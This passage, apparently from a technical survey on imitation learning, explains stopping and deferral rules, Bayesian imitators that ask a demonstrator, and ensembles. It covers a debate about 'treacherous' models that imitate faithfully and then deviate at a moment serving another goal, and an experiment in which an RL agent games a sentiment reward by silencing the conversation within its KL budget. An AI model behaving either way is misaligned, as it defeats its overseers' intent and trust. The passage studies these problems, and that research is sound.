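A rule that stops the car at the first disagreement is too coarse for stochastic policies, because it would stop the car at every yellow light if the braking probabilities differed even slightly. Ignoring small differences isn't safe either, since they can add up and take the car far from the demonstrator's path. Goel and colleagues therefore sum the differences along the drive and stop the car when the total becomes too large.

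### A budget for divergence

The acting policy π₀ is now the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The learner picks validators by the same kind of game as before, from the log-loss version space with tolerance γ used in the pairwise overlap bounds. For each validator, the car adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the validator and π₀ over the situations it has met so far. When a situation takes any validator's total above a budget θ, the car stops before acting. The distance doesn't depend on the action taken, so the learner can still test validators on recordings without actions.

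Here is a short drive with one validator:

| Step | Situation | π₀ brakes | Validator brakes | Squared distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight dry road | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yellow light | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Gentle bend | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Wet bend | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 5 | Icy bend | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.293 | 0.329 |

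With θ = 0.1, the car handles the first four situations itself and stops before acting at the icy bend. With θ = 0.03 it would stop at the wet bend, and with θ = 0.5 it would drive on over the ice. Small differences add up, so twenty gentle bends in a row would exhaust a budget of 0.1. For deterministic policies each distance is either 0 or 1, so any θ below 1 gives the first-disagreement rule again.

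### What the budget guarantees

Let K be the number of validators, which is 2/η times log₂(4/δ), with both factors rounded up. With enough data, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Goel and colleagues prove that

stopping rate in M ≤ K·(12/θ + 48)·γ,

D² ≤ 3(θ + η).

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of drives under π₀ and under the demonstrator in the test environment N. Each drive is cut off where the rule fires and includes the situation in which the car stops.

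The first bound doesn't contain the length of the drive because the proof uses the closeness of the surviving policies over whole dry drives, rather than adding up the chances of a false alarm at each step. The overlap between two policies over a whole drive, measured by Σ√(pq), is an average of products of their overlaps at each step. A drive whose running total exceeds θ contributes at most e^(−θ) to this average instead of 1. If many drives exceeded θ, the two policies would be further apart than the demonstrations allow.

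For the second bound, suppose the demonstrator's policy were itself a validator. The car would then stop before its distance from the demonstrator exceeded θ, and D² would be at most θ. The actual validators sometimes react later than the demonstrator's policy would, which raises the bound to 3(θ + η).

A smaller budget keeps the car closer to the demonstrator on ice but causes more false alarms on dry roads. For the class with log|Π| = 10 and δ = 0.05, keeping the total variation distance between the stopped drives to at most 10% means setting θ and η to about 0.0008 each, which requires 16,800 validators. Also reducing the stopping rate to 10% takes about 37 billion demonstrations and 1.6 billion test recordings. For deterministic policies, the bounds in the previous section give a regret of 10% of C_max and a stopping rate of 10% with about 70,000 demonstrations and 340,000 recordings.

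Goel and colleagues' experiment suggests that these bounds are very pessimistic. They used a computer game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The demonstrations came from a version without wind, while the test version had a steady wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 demonstrations, 30 test recordings, three validators and θ = 2, the learned policy almost never handed over control without wind but did so reliably in the wind. With larger budgets, handovers in the wind became rarer and the cost approached that of the learned policy on its own. The theorem can't explain this success because D² is never more than 1, which makes the bound 3(θ + η) uninformative unless θ + η is below one third. With a budget of 2, even deterministic policies could disagree completely twice. Goel and colleagues also know of no efficient way to find validators for the stochastic rule in large classes.

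### Counting the rest of the drive

Stopped regret ignores the state the car is in at handover. Suppose a crash has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0. The car approaches an icy bend at full speed, and the rule hands control to the demonstrator just before the bend. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the stopped regret is zero. But if the demonstrator crashes in 40% of such handovers, and would have crashed in only 1% of drives if driving the whole way, the handover came too late.

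Switched regret counts this. The switched policy lets the learner drive until τ and the demonstrator from then on. Its regret is the expected cost of the whole switched drive minus the expected cost when the demonstrator drives throughout:

switched regret = J(learner until τ, then π*) − J(π*),

where J is the expected cost of a whole drive in N. In the example it is 39 percentage points.

For deterministic policies, the regret bound from the previous section also covers switched regret. If the rule triggers in time, the demonstrator takes over in a state that its own actions would have led to, so the rest of the drive adds no regret either.

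The same issue arises when a language model hands an unfinished text to a stronger one. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) studies a single handover, after which the expert completes the sequence. The loss counts errors in the part that the model wrote and adds a penalty for using the expert that depends on that part. But the rule chooses the handover point from the input alone, before the model has written anything, whereas a policy driving a car can wait to see whether the car meets ice before handing over.

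### Why the stronger guarantee can need less data

Goel and colleagues prove a faster rate for switched regret than for stopped regret when the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the expected cost, even though switched regret also includes everything that happens after the handover.

Converting the Hellinger distance to total variation bounds stopped regret by C_max·√2·D. The budget θ limits D², so halving this bound requires cutting θ and η to a quarter of their values.

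For switched regret, they can use the fact that the demonstrator drives after the handover in both of the drives they compare. Given the same drive so far, every continuation has the same probability in both. The squared Hellinger distance between the whole drives is therefore no larger than between the stopped ones, and a theorem about whole drives from Foster and colleagues applies. Up to a negligible term, it gives

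switched regret ≤ √(12σ²·D²) + (a term of order C_max·log C_max)·D².

(Foster and colleagues have 6 instead of 12 because of their different definition of D². Goel and colleagues keep the 6, but this doesn't affect the rates.)

The variance σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices matter. At each step, the expected remaining cost after the demonstrator's chosen action may differ from its average over the actions the demonstrator might have chosen. σ² is the expected sum of the squares of these differences over the drive. Randomly choosing which side of a pothole to pass adds nothing to σ² if both sides are equally safe. If σ is zero, as it is for a deterministic demonstrator, only the term in D² remains, and halving the regret only requires halving θ and η.

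Stopped regret can't benefit in the same way, because stopping halfway can make a harmless choice matter. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin between two routes, each with one toll, which comes early on one route and late on the other. Both routes cost the same in total, so σ = 0. If fog makes the car stop halfway on either route, a learner that takes the early-toll route with probability 0.6 has paid 0.6 tolls on average by then, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrator. Its stopped regret is 0.1 tolls, almost exactly the most that the conversion √2·D allows, although D² is only 0.005 and the switched regret is zero.

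As a partial remedy, Goel and colleagues suggest comparing the learner's cost before the stop with the demonstrator's cost for the entire drive. Since costs are never negative, this difference is at most the switched regret and shrinks at least as fast. But it is a lenient measure. In the toll example it is −0.4, so the learner appears to beat the demonstrator when it only failed to copy the demonstrator exactly. Goel and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or proof could give a faster rate for the original stopped regret.

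### How many demonstrations stochastic policies need

ε is the target for both the stopping rate and the regret as a fraction of C_max. For stochastic policies, the table gives the rates for switched regret, and the requirement is the larger of the two parts. The table omits constants, logarithms and the size of the class.

| Case | Demonstrations | Factor when ε halves | Test recordings | Factor when ε halves |
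|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policies | 1/ε² | 4 | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Stochastic, cost-driven part | 1/ε³ | 8 | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Stochastic, variance-driven part | (σ/C_max)⁴/ε⁵ | 32 | (σ/C_max)⁴/ε⁴ | 16 |

The exponents for the number of demonstrations follow from the stopping bound. The number of validators grows like 1/η, and the bound multiplies it by 12/θ, so with η = θ, keeping the stopping rate below ε takes on the order of 1/(θ²ε) demonstrations. If the regret is proportional to D², θ can be proportional to ε, which gives on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations. This rises to 1/ε⁵ if the regret is proportional to D, because θ then has to shrink like ε². For stopped regret, the proved rate is 1/ε⁵ regardless of the variance.

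The variance-driven part is larger when σ/C_max exceeds √ε, again ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues show that σ² is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total cost. If the only cost is 1 for a crash and the demonstrator crashes in a fraction p of test drives, this variance is p(1 − p), so σ is below √p. The better rate therefore applies whenever p is at most ε, the error the designer is willing to accept. That seems reasonable for a careful driver, but p is the crash rate on ice, where even a careful driver may crash more than usual.

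Goel and colleagues also prove that some problems with stochastic policies require on the order of log|Π|/ε³ demonstrations, even for single decisions. Their construction looks like this with ε = 1%:

1. There are 1,000 equally common training situations, and the test uses only 20 of them. The learner knows which ones.
2. In each of the 20, one of two actions is free and the other costs 1. The demonstrator takes the free action with probability 0.54. The learner doesn't know which action this is, so the class has 2²⁰ policies.
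3. The 20 situations make up 2% of the training distribution. A learner that may defer in only 1% of training situations must act in at least half of them.
4. A learner that guesses which action the demonstrator favours is right half the time, and its expected cost is 4 percentage points above the demonstrator's wherever it acts. Acting in half of the test situations gives a regret of 2%, which is too much.

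To do better, the learner has to tell a 54% chance from a 46% chance, which takes on the order of a hundred observations. Each situation appears about once in 1,000 demonstrations, so the learner needs on the order of 100,000 of them. Halving ε makes the test situations half as common in training and halves the difference between the two probabilities. Detecting the smaller difference takes four times as many observations, so the total rises by a factor of eight. The proof assumes that the learner follows a policy from the class, as SeqRejectron does.

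As Goel and colleagues point out, the exponent matches the cost-driven part of the upper bound, but a gap remains between the full bounds. The demonstrator in this construction chooses between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1 with nearly equal probability, so σ is about half of C_max. For such a demonstrator the proved upper bound is 1/ε⁵, and the true rate could be anywhere between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁵. If the variance is close to zero, the construction doesn't apply, and the remaining lower bound is the 1/ε² for deterministic policies, compared with an upper bound of 1/ε³. Some dependence on variance is unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues show that even without a change of environment, and with only two policies in the class, regret may shrink no faster than σ/√n with n demonstrations.

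### When the baseline is not the demonstrator

All of these results for switched regret assume that the demonstrator takes over. Often it is some other baseline, such as a program that brakes and pulls over. Let V*(s) be the demonstrator's expected remaining cost from situation s, also called the cost-to-go, and let V_b(s) be the baseline's. The expected cost of the whole drive is the learner's cost before τ plus V_b at the handover. Adding and subtracting V* at the handover gives

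total regret = switched regret + Pr(handover) × (average of V_b − V* over the handover situations).

This is exact. On dry roads, completeness keeps the probability of a handover below ε, so the second term is at most ε·C_max however bad the baseline is. On ice, the rule may fire on almost every drive, so the total regret may include almost the entire gap.

The average covers only the situations in which the rule fires. Suppose the demonstrator enters icy bends at 50 km/h and steers through them, crashing 1% of the time. The learner copies this perfectly until a validator disagrees mid-bend, which happens in 10% of test drives, and the baseline takes over and brakes hard. The baseline crashes as rarely as the demonstrator on straight roads, but 40% of the time when it takes over halfway through an icy bend. The switched regret is zero, but the total regret is 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.01), or 3.9 percentage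 points. Neither more demonstrations nor a better copy of the demonstrator would help, because the baseline often crashes from a state that the demonstrator handles easily.

A robotaxi accident in October 2023 shows how much harm a baseline can do. A Cruise car ran over a pedestrian, who ended up underneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the car stopped, mistook the accident for a side impact and almost immediately began to pull over to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", dragging the pedestrian along. The car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise then recalled the software of 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so this baseline would have scored well in a test on typical ones. In Wuhan,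 by contrast, cars caused harm by staying where they were.

A designer can at least run the stopping rule on the test recordings and test the baseline from the situations where the rule fires. The recordings show the demonstrator's driving, not the car's, but under the guarantee the two are close up to the stop. The baseline's expected remaining cost after handovers therefore differs between them by at most C_max times the total variation distance between the stopped drives. The designer still needs a simulator or a test track that behaves like the icy road.

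### Handing over while the baseline can still cope

The Hellinger budget measures how far the policies have diverged, not what the baseline can do. Control engineers start from the baseline instead. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which it stays safe at every future time. Outside this set, the policy will eventually have an accident, even if the car is still unharmed. Some of these states are recoverable because different actions could bring the car back into the set. Guan and Li train a correction that acts only in recoverable states and then returns control to the original policy. In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios, it reduced safety incidents by 48%. A similar correction could bring a car back to a state that the baseline can handle, but Guan and Li's correction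 still left about half of the incidents.

A safer approach is to stay in states that the baseline can handle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that check this before each action. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates the learner acting for one more short interval and the baseline then taking over. The learner may act only if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a state where the baseline can remain safe indefinitely. Otherwise the baseline takes over at once, which is safe because the previous check covered this handover.

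This check can stop a learner that was in no danger. For example, shielding stops a car before a short tunnel because the baseline would have no room to pull over inside. A related method, gatekeeper, also checks later handovers. It finds that the car can drive through and pull over on the other side, so it lets the learner continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learner continue in every state where shielding does.

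Unlike SeqRejectron, both methods need a model of how the car responds. With typical friction values, a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop on dry asphalt and about 140 metres on ice. A check based on the dry-road model would approve a handover 50 metres before an obstacle, and on ice the car would hit it. A designer could assume ice everywhere, but the car would also have to slow down or hand over on many dry roads.

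## A Bayesian imitator that asks the demonstrator online

The rules for whole drives use data from many separate drives, each with a fresh start, but some tasks can't be restarted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give an example in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*: when imitating a sales representative who emails clients, nobody can restart a relationship after a bad message. Their imitator has a single endless episode and begins without any demonstrations. At each step it either acts or asks the demonstrator to choose the action, which gives it one more observation to learn from.

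The environment can be anything, and the demonstrator's choices can be random and depend on everything that has happened so far. The demonstrator's policy must belong to the class Π, which can be infinite as long as its members can be listed one by one, as computer programs can. Li and colleagues' learner also asked for help while acting, but its candidate policies were deterministic, so it could rule them out one by one. This imitator has to track how probable each policy is instead, because the policies can be random.

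The main reason to ask the demonstrator here is to protect against mistakes that nobody can undo, rather than to save data. Foster and colleagues show that when episodes do restart, a learner that chooses when to consult the demonstrator cannot in general manage with fewer consulted episodes than plain copying needs, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Which policies the imitator takes seriously

The imitator gives every policy in Π a positive prior weight, and these weights add up to 1. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator computes posterior weights by multiplying each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions carry no information about the demonstrator, so they don't change the weights.

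The imitator then ranks the policies by posterior weight. A policy belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all policies down to and including its own rank, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose there are four policies and the car is approaching a yellow light:

| Policy | Posterior weight | Share of the weight down to its rank | Probability of braking |
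|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The imitator applies the pointwise-minimum rule to the top set and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. With α = 0.1, the top set is A and B, so the imitator brakes with probability 0.7, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, the top set also includes C, and the probability of asking rises to 0.4. With α = 0.01, the top set includes all four, and the probability of asking is 0.8.

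The top set never contains more than 1/α policies, because the n-th ranked policy can hold at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n policies. The rule therefore still works for an infinite class, where the minimum over all policies would usually be zero. But if α is above one half, the top set contains only the leading policy, and the imitator never asks the demonstrator.

### The truth stays in the top set

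Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, this policy is in the top set at every step of the endless episode.

The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior weight on the demonstrator's policy, which starts at 1/w. When the demonstrator takes an action, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by the action's average probability under the whole class, divided by its probability under the demonstrator's policy. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so the inverse does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the posterior weight is above α, so the policy stays in the top set.

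As long as the demonstrator's policy is among those the imitator is considering, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be. If the demonstrator's policy has a prior weight of one in a million, the designer needs an α of 10⁻⁸ to be 99% confident that this limit holds.

### How often the imitator asks

Let qₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, and let A be the number of possible actions. The expected sum of qₜ³ over all steps is at most

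S = A·(24/w + 12) / α³.

A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many questions. If qₜ fell like 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking. However, the expected number of questions over T steps is at most T^(2/3)·S^(1/3), so the share of steps with a question falls towards zero.

The theorem limits how much the imitator asks in total, but not when it asks. A car could ask almost nothing for years and then ask constantly during its first icy week, which is what its owner should want.

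The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the learner sees every action the demonstrator takes. The learner averages the predictions of the n most probable policies, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected sum of this average's squared errors, over all actions and steps, is at most 6/w + 3. Averaging over the whole class would give a smaller total, of order log(1/w). But the top n policies change as data arrive, and these changes can increase the total by as much as 1/w.

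Two such averages, over the top n policies and over the top n − 1, determine the n-th policy's own prediction. If that policy holds a share α of the weight, calculating its prediction this way magnifies errors by up to 1/α and squared errors by up to 1/α². The top set has at most 1/α members, which adds a third factor of 1/α, so the members' squared errors total at most (24/w + 12)/α³.

The probability of asking, qₜ, equals the total shortfall between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the smallest ones in the top set. Its square is at most A times the sum of the squared shortfalls. If the imitator saw every demonstrator action, this would bound the sum of qₜ². But it sees the demonstrator act only when it asks, so each step contributes qₜ·qₜ², and the bound is on the sum of qₜ³.

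### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

To compare the imitator's chance of causing some disaster with the demonstrator's, which may be very small, Cohen and colleagues assume that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. This assumption would fail for a self-driving car if other drivers cut in more aggressively when they saw that a computer was driving.

Like any handover to the demonstrator, asking raises the total probability of an action at that step by a factor of at most 1 + qₜ, where qₜ is the query probability. Because the imitator continues after every answer, these factors multiply across steps. Over 100 steps with a query probability of 0.1, the bound is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

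Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let P be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the demonstrator's policy stays in the top set. The proof gives

p ≥ P·exp(−(t²S/P)^(1/3)).

When p is extremely small, this limits P to roughly t²S/(ln(1/p))³. The limit goes to zero as p does, but only polylogarithmically. Cutting it by a factor of 1,000 requires the demonstrator's probability to fall from p to about p¹⁰.

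The limit is below 1 only if p is smaller than exp(−(t²S)^(1/3)). Even in an easy case, with two equally likely policies, two actions, 1,000 steps and α = 0.01, the demonstrator's probability has to be below about 10^(−21,000). The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any disaster that people could realistically worry about.

It is much more useful for things the demonstrator would never do. If p is zero, P is zero too, however many questions the imitator asks. The only remaining risk is that the demonstrator's policy drops out of the top set, which has probability at most α/w over the endless episode. If the human driver would never take an icy bend at full speed, the imitator almost certainly won't either.

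A regret bound doesn't offer this. Suppose a rule guarantees a regret of at most 1% of C_max, the largest possible cost. That bound permits the probability of disaster to rise from 1% to 2%, or from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second increase is much more worrying, because when people keep an outcome that rare, they usually have a good reason. They also point out that real harms may have no largest possible cost. In that case a regret bound that is a multiple of C_max guarantees nothing, but their own result doesn't assume a largest cost.

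### A toy experiment with demanding clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a simulated travel agency. At each step, one of three clients may want a restaurant recommendation, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. The demonstrator answers with four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, or does nothing if nobody asks, so there are 17 possible actions. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 probabilities give a class of 3¹² = 531,441 policies, including the demonstrator's.

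A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after the first recommendation without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests. No client quit in any run.

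For the same numbers, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem gives no useful bound for this experiment. Its guarantee about unlikely events would apply only to events with a probability below about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹).

A rough calculation explains the actual number of questions. A wrong policy leaves the top set once it is about 10¹⁴ times less probable than the leading ones, which takes about 46.5 bits of evidence. If a feature's true probability is 2/3, each recommendation provides an average of a third of a bit of evidence against 1/3. Excluding that alternative should therefore take about 140 recommendations per client, or about 420 for all three. Chance variation adds some more questions, because the imitator has to wait for the slowest feature. By this estimate, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Changing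 α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double it but multiply S by 10⁴².

So the theorem shows that questions become rarer, but it is useless for predicting how many there will be. The experiment isn't much of a guide either. It is unusually easy because every request provides evidence against nearly all the wrong policies at once. There could be far more questions if the wrong policies behaved exactly like the demonstrator until some rare moment.

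### The dependence on the prior weight

Because α must be smaller than w, a bound containing 1/(α³w) grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. For a million equally likely policies with two actions, requiring 99% confidence that the true policy stays in the top set makes S about 5 × 10³¹. Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

They suggest that some initial training would help. If the demonstrator acts for the first N steps, the imitator can use the resulting posterior weights as its new prior. When half of the weight is on policies that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true policy, so 20 such observations could raise a policy with a weight of one in a million to among the most heavily weighted. But if each wrong policy errs only once, and each at a different time, an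 observation removes just one of them, as with lone exceptions.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this objection more precise in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), an online post that announced the result. Take N deterministic policies and N decisions, with a different policy disagreeing with all the others at each decision. At one decision, the dissenter is the demonstrator's policy and the others would all cause a catastrophe. At the rest, the dissenter is wrong. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it may have to ask N times. No rule that reliably avoids the catastrophe can do better, so in the worst case the number of questions grows at least like 1/w. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a human, which would make even this much smaller number hopelessly large.

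Michael Cohen accepted the example but thought real data was unlikely to look like it. Most wrong models would fail to predict something as specific as the next paragraph a person writes, so at first the number of questions should grow only with log(1/w). "Treacherous" models might remain, which can predict the demonstrator perfectly but are built to deviate at a moment that serves some other goal. The number of questions would then depend on how much more prior weight these models have than the true one.

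The two disagreed about that ratio. Cohen thought a treacherous model should need a longer program than an honest model, and so have a lower prior weight, because it has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might derive an accurate model of a human by reasoning, while writing the same model out directly would take far more space. If models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits in favour of the treacherous ones would be unsurprising and would multiply the number of questions by 2¹⁰⁰. Neither had a proof, and the exchange ended without agreement.

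### Kosoy's sketch of a better bound

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning for AI alignment, sketched a rule with a better bound for deterministic policies and two actions. The designer needs two numbers: a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, and an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of malign policies. The rule works like this:

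1. Discard every policy with a prior weight below δ.
2. At each decision, add up the prior weights of the policies that favour each action, counting only those that no answer has contradicted.
3. If all of these policies favour one action, or if it leads by more than ε, take it.
4. Otherwise ask the demonstrator.

At first, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) answers, the remaining weight is of order ε. Each further answer removes at least one policy with a weight of at least δ, so the learner may ask on the order of ε/δ more questions. With ε = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, the total is up to roughly 1,000 questions, compared with up to a million for the unanimity rule.

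Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic demonstrators, and guessed that stochastic ones would need on the order of (ε/δ)² questions. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend to stochastic demonstrators, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum. The size of ε/δ also remains in dispute, because it is much the same ratio as before.

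Kosoy's learner asks less often because it relies on a weaker kind of safety. Kosoy assumes that the learner is safe whenever it follows a prior without malign policies, so it may act even when the demonstrator's policy disagrees. This assumption is doubtful on ice, because policies that have only had to fit driving on dry roads can be wrong about an icy bend without being malign. If the policies that favour full speed outweigh the others by more than ε, the car takes the bend at full speed without asking. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would at least have a good chance of asking, because it asks if even one policy in the top set disagrees.

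### Choosing α, and demonstrators outside the class

Another commenter, Koen Holtman, gave an example in which α is too large. Suppose 10 billion equally likely policies have all fitted the data so far, and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10,000 of them, so the true policy is almost certainly missing. If the others all first cause harm at the same moment, the imitator will follow them without asking the demonstrator. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the true policy starts in the top set and very probably stays there, so its disagreement at that moment triggers a question.

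A mistake of this kind may also be permanent. Once the top set contains a single policy, the imitator never asks again, and without answers the posterior weights never change. The designer therefore has to set α well below w without knowing w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude lower, but can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which depends entirely on the prior. Lowering α might add only a few questions if their number grows with log(1/α), as in the toy experiment, but could add impractically many if it grows with 1/α³.

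Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming realizability is a weakness, since a computer model of a person will never be exactly right. If the demonstrator's policy isn't in Π, the top set can't contain the true policy, and none of the guarantees hold. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest policy in Π rarely caused harm, but they haven't proved this.

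Even under realizability, nobody can compute the posterior weights for a class rich enough to contain a human driver. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that training a neural network yields one model that fits well, not a ranked list of all the plausible ones. Another commenter worried that the networks in an ensemble could share the same errors. Cohen agreed that they could, and claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

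### Why a KL penalty does not replace asking

Developers of language models have a more practical way to keep a system close to human behaviour. They train a base model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalising the KL divergence from the new policy to the base model. The system never has to stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this method isn't a safe substitute for asking.

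The penalty would work well if the base were the trusted demonstrator, because a policy with a finite KL divergence to the demonstrator gives probability zero to everything the demonstrator would never do. But a base model only approximates the demonstrator, and training makes the divergence small in the opposite direction, from the demonstrator to the model. Suppose the demonstrator never takes an icy bend at full speed, while the base model does so with probability 0.5%. The divergence from the demonstrator to the base is only 0.005. A new policy that copies the base exactly has no penalty, but the divergence from that policy to the demonstrator is infinite.

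Cohen and colleagues prove that more data barely helps with this problem. Their ideal Bayesian imitator averages over all computable policies, with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of program length. Every policy in this class has a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, such as an icy road, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Dry-road data can't change this ratio, because the two policies make the same predictions until the first icy road.

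After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that switches to this behaviour has a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits over the rest of its lifetime. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

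This matters if the highest rewards come from bad behaviour, as they can when the reward is only a rough measure of what people want. Penalizing total variation distance instead would be worse, because such a constraint makes only the reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the base is the demonstrator itself.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats.

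With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same things less consistently. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

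A budget of 10 nats lets an agent reliably do something to which the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student in this way in fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model had learned from. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies was at least as large, although the budget per token was smaller. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token.

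The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof relies on behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence is simple regardless of the reward. The harm was also slight, and the ideal imitator in the theorem is very different from a trained network.

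As a remedy, they propose using the earlier imitator's minimum over the top set as the base. While the demonstrator's policy is in the top set, the KL divergence from any policy to this minimum is at least as large as the KL divergence from that policy to the demonstrator's. A policy that stays within the KL budget for the minimum therefore also stays within it for the demonstrator.

But the agent may then need to ask the demonstrator questions again, because where the policies in the top set disagree, there may be no way to act within the budget. If the policies have no overlap, every action has an infinite penalty. The agent must then be free not to act, and ideally it asks the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this remedy, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the top set for a large model. They suggest that an ensemble of trained models might be a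 step towards such an approximation. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, however, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the main possibilities the data leave open.

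## Ensembles of trained networks as deferral triggers

For a large neural network, nobody can list all the policies that fit the demonstrations or calculate how probable each one is. Engineers instead train a few networks on the same demonstrations, and the machine defers when their outputs differ too much. The networks in this ensemble differ because each starts from different random weights, sees the demonstrations in a different order, or trains on a different random sample of them.

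Suppose each of K members proposes an action aₖ(s) in situation s, such as a target speed. *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the usual formulas for the mean and the spread:

ā(s) = (1/K)·Σ aₖ(s)

σ(s) = √((1/K)·Σ (aₖ(s) − ā(s))²)

The car takes the mean action ā(s) if σ(s) is at most a threshold χ, and otherwise it defers. Here are two decisions with five members:

| Bend | Proposed speeds (km/h) | Mean | Spread σ |
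|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 48, 50, 51, 49, 52 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Icy | 50, 46, 31, 52, 26 | 41 | 10.5 |

With χ = 5 km/h, the car takes the dry bend at 50 km/h and defers at the icy one. The unanimity rule would defer at both, since five networks almost never output exactly the same number. The threshold lets the car ignore harmless differences, but the guarantee that came with unanimity no longer holds.

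Averaging the members' actions also works badly when there are several good actions. If two members steer one metre to the left of a pothole and three steer one metre to the right, the mean path goes almost straight through it. The standard deviation is 0.98 metres, so a sensible threshold makes the car defer, even though any single member would have avoided the pothole.

### From a learned error predictor to an ensemble

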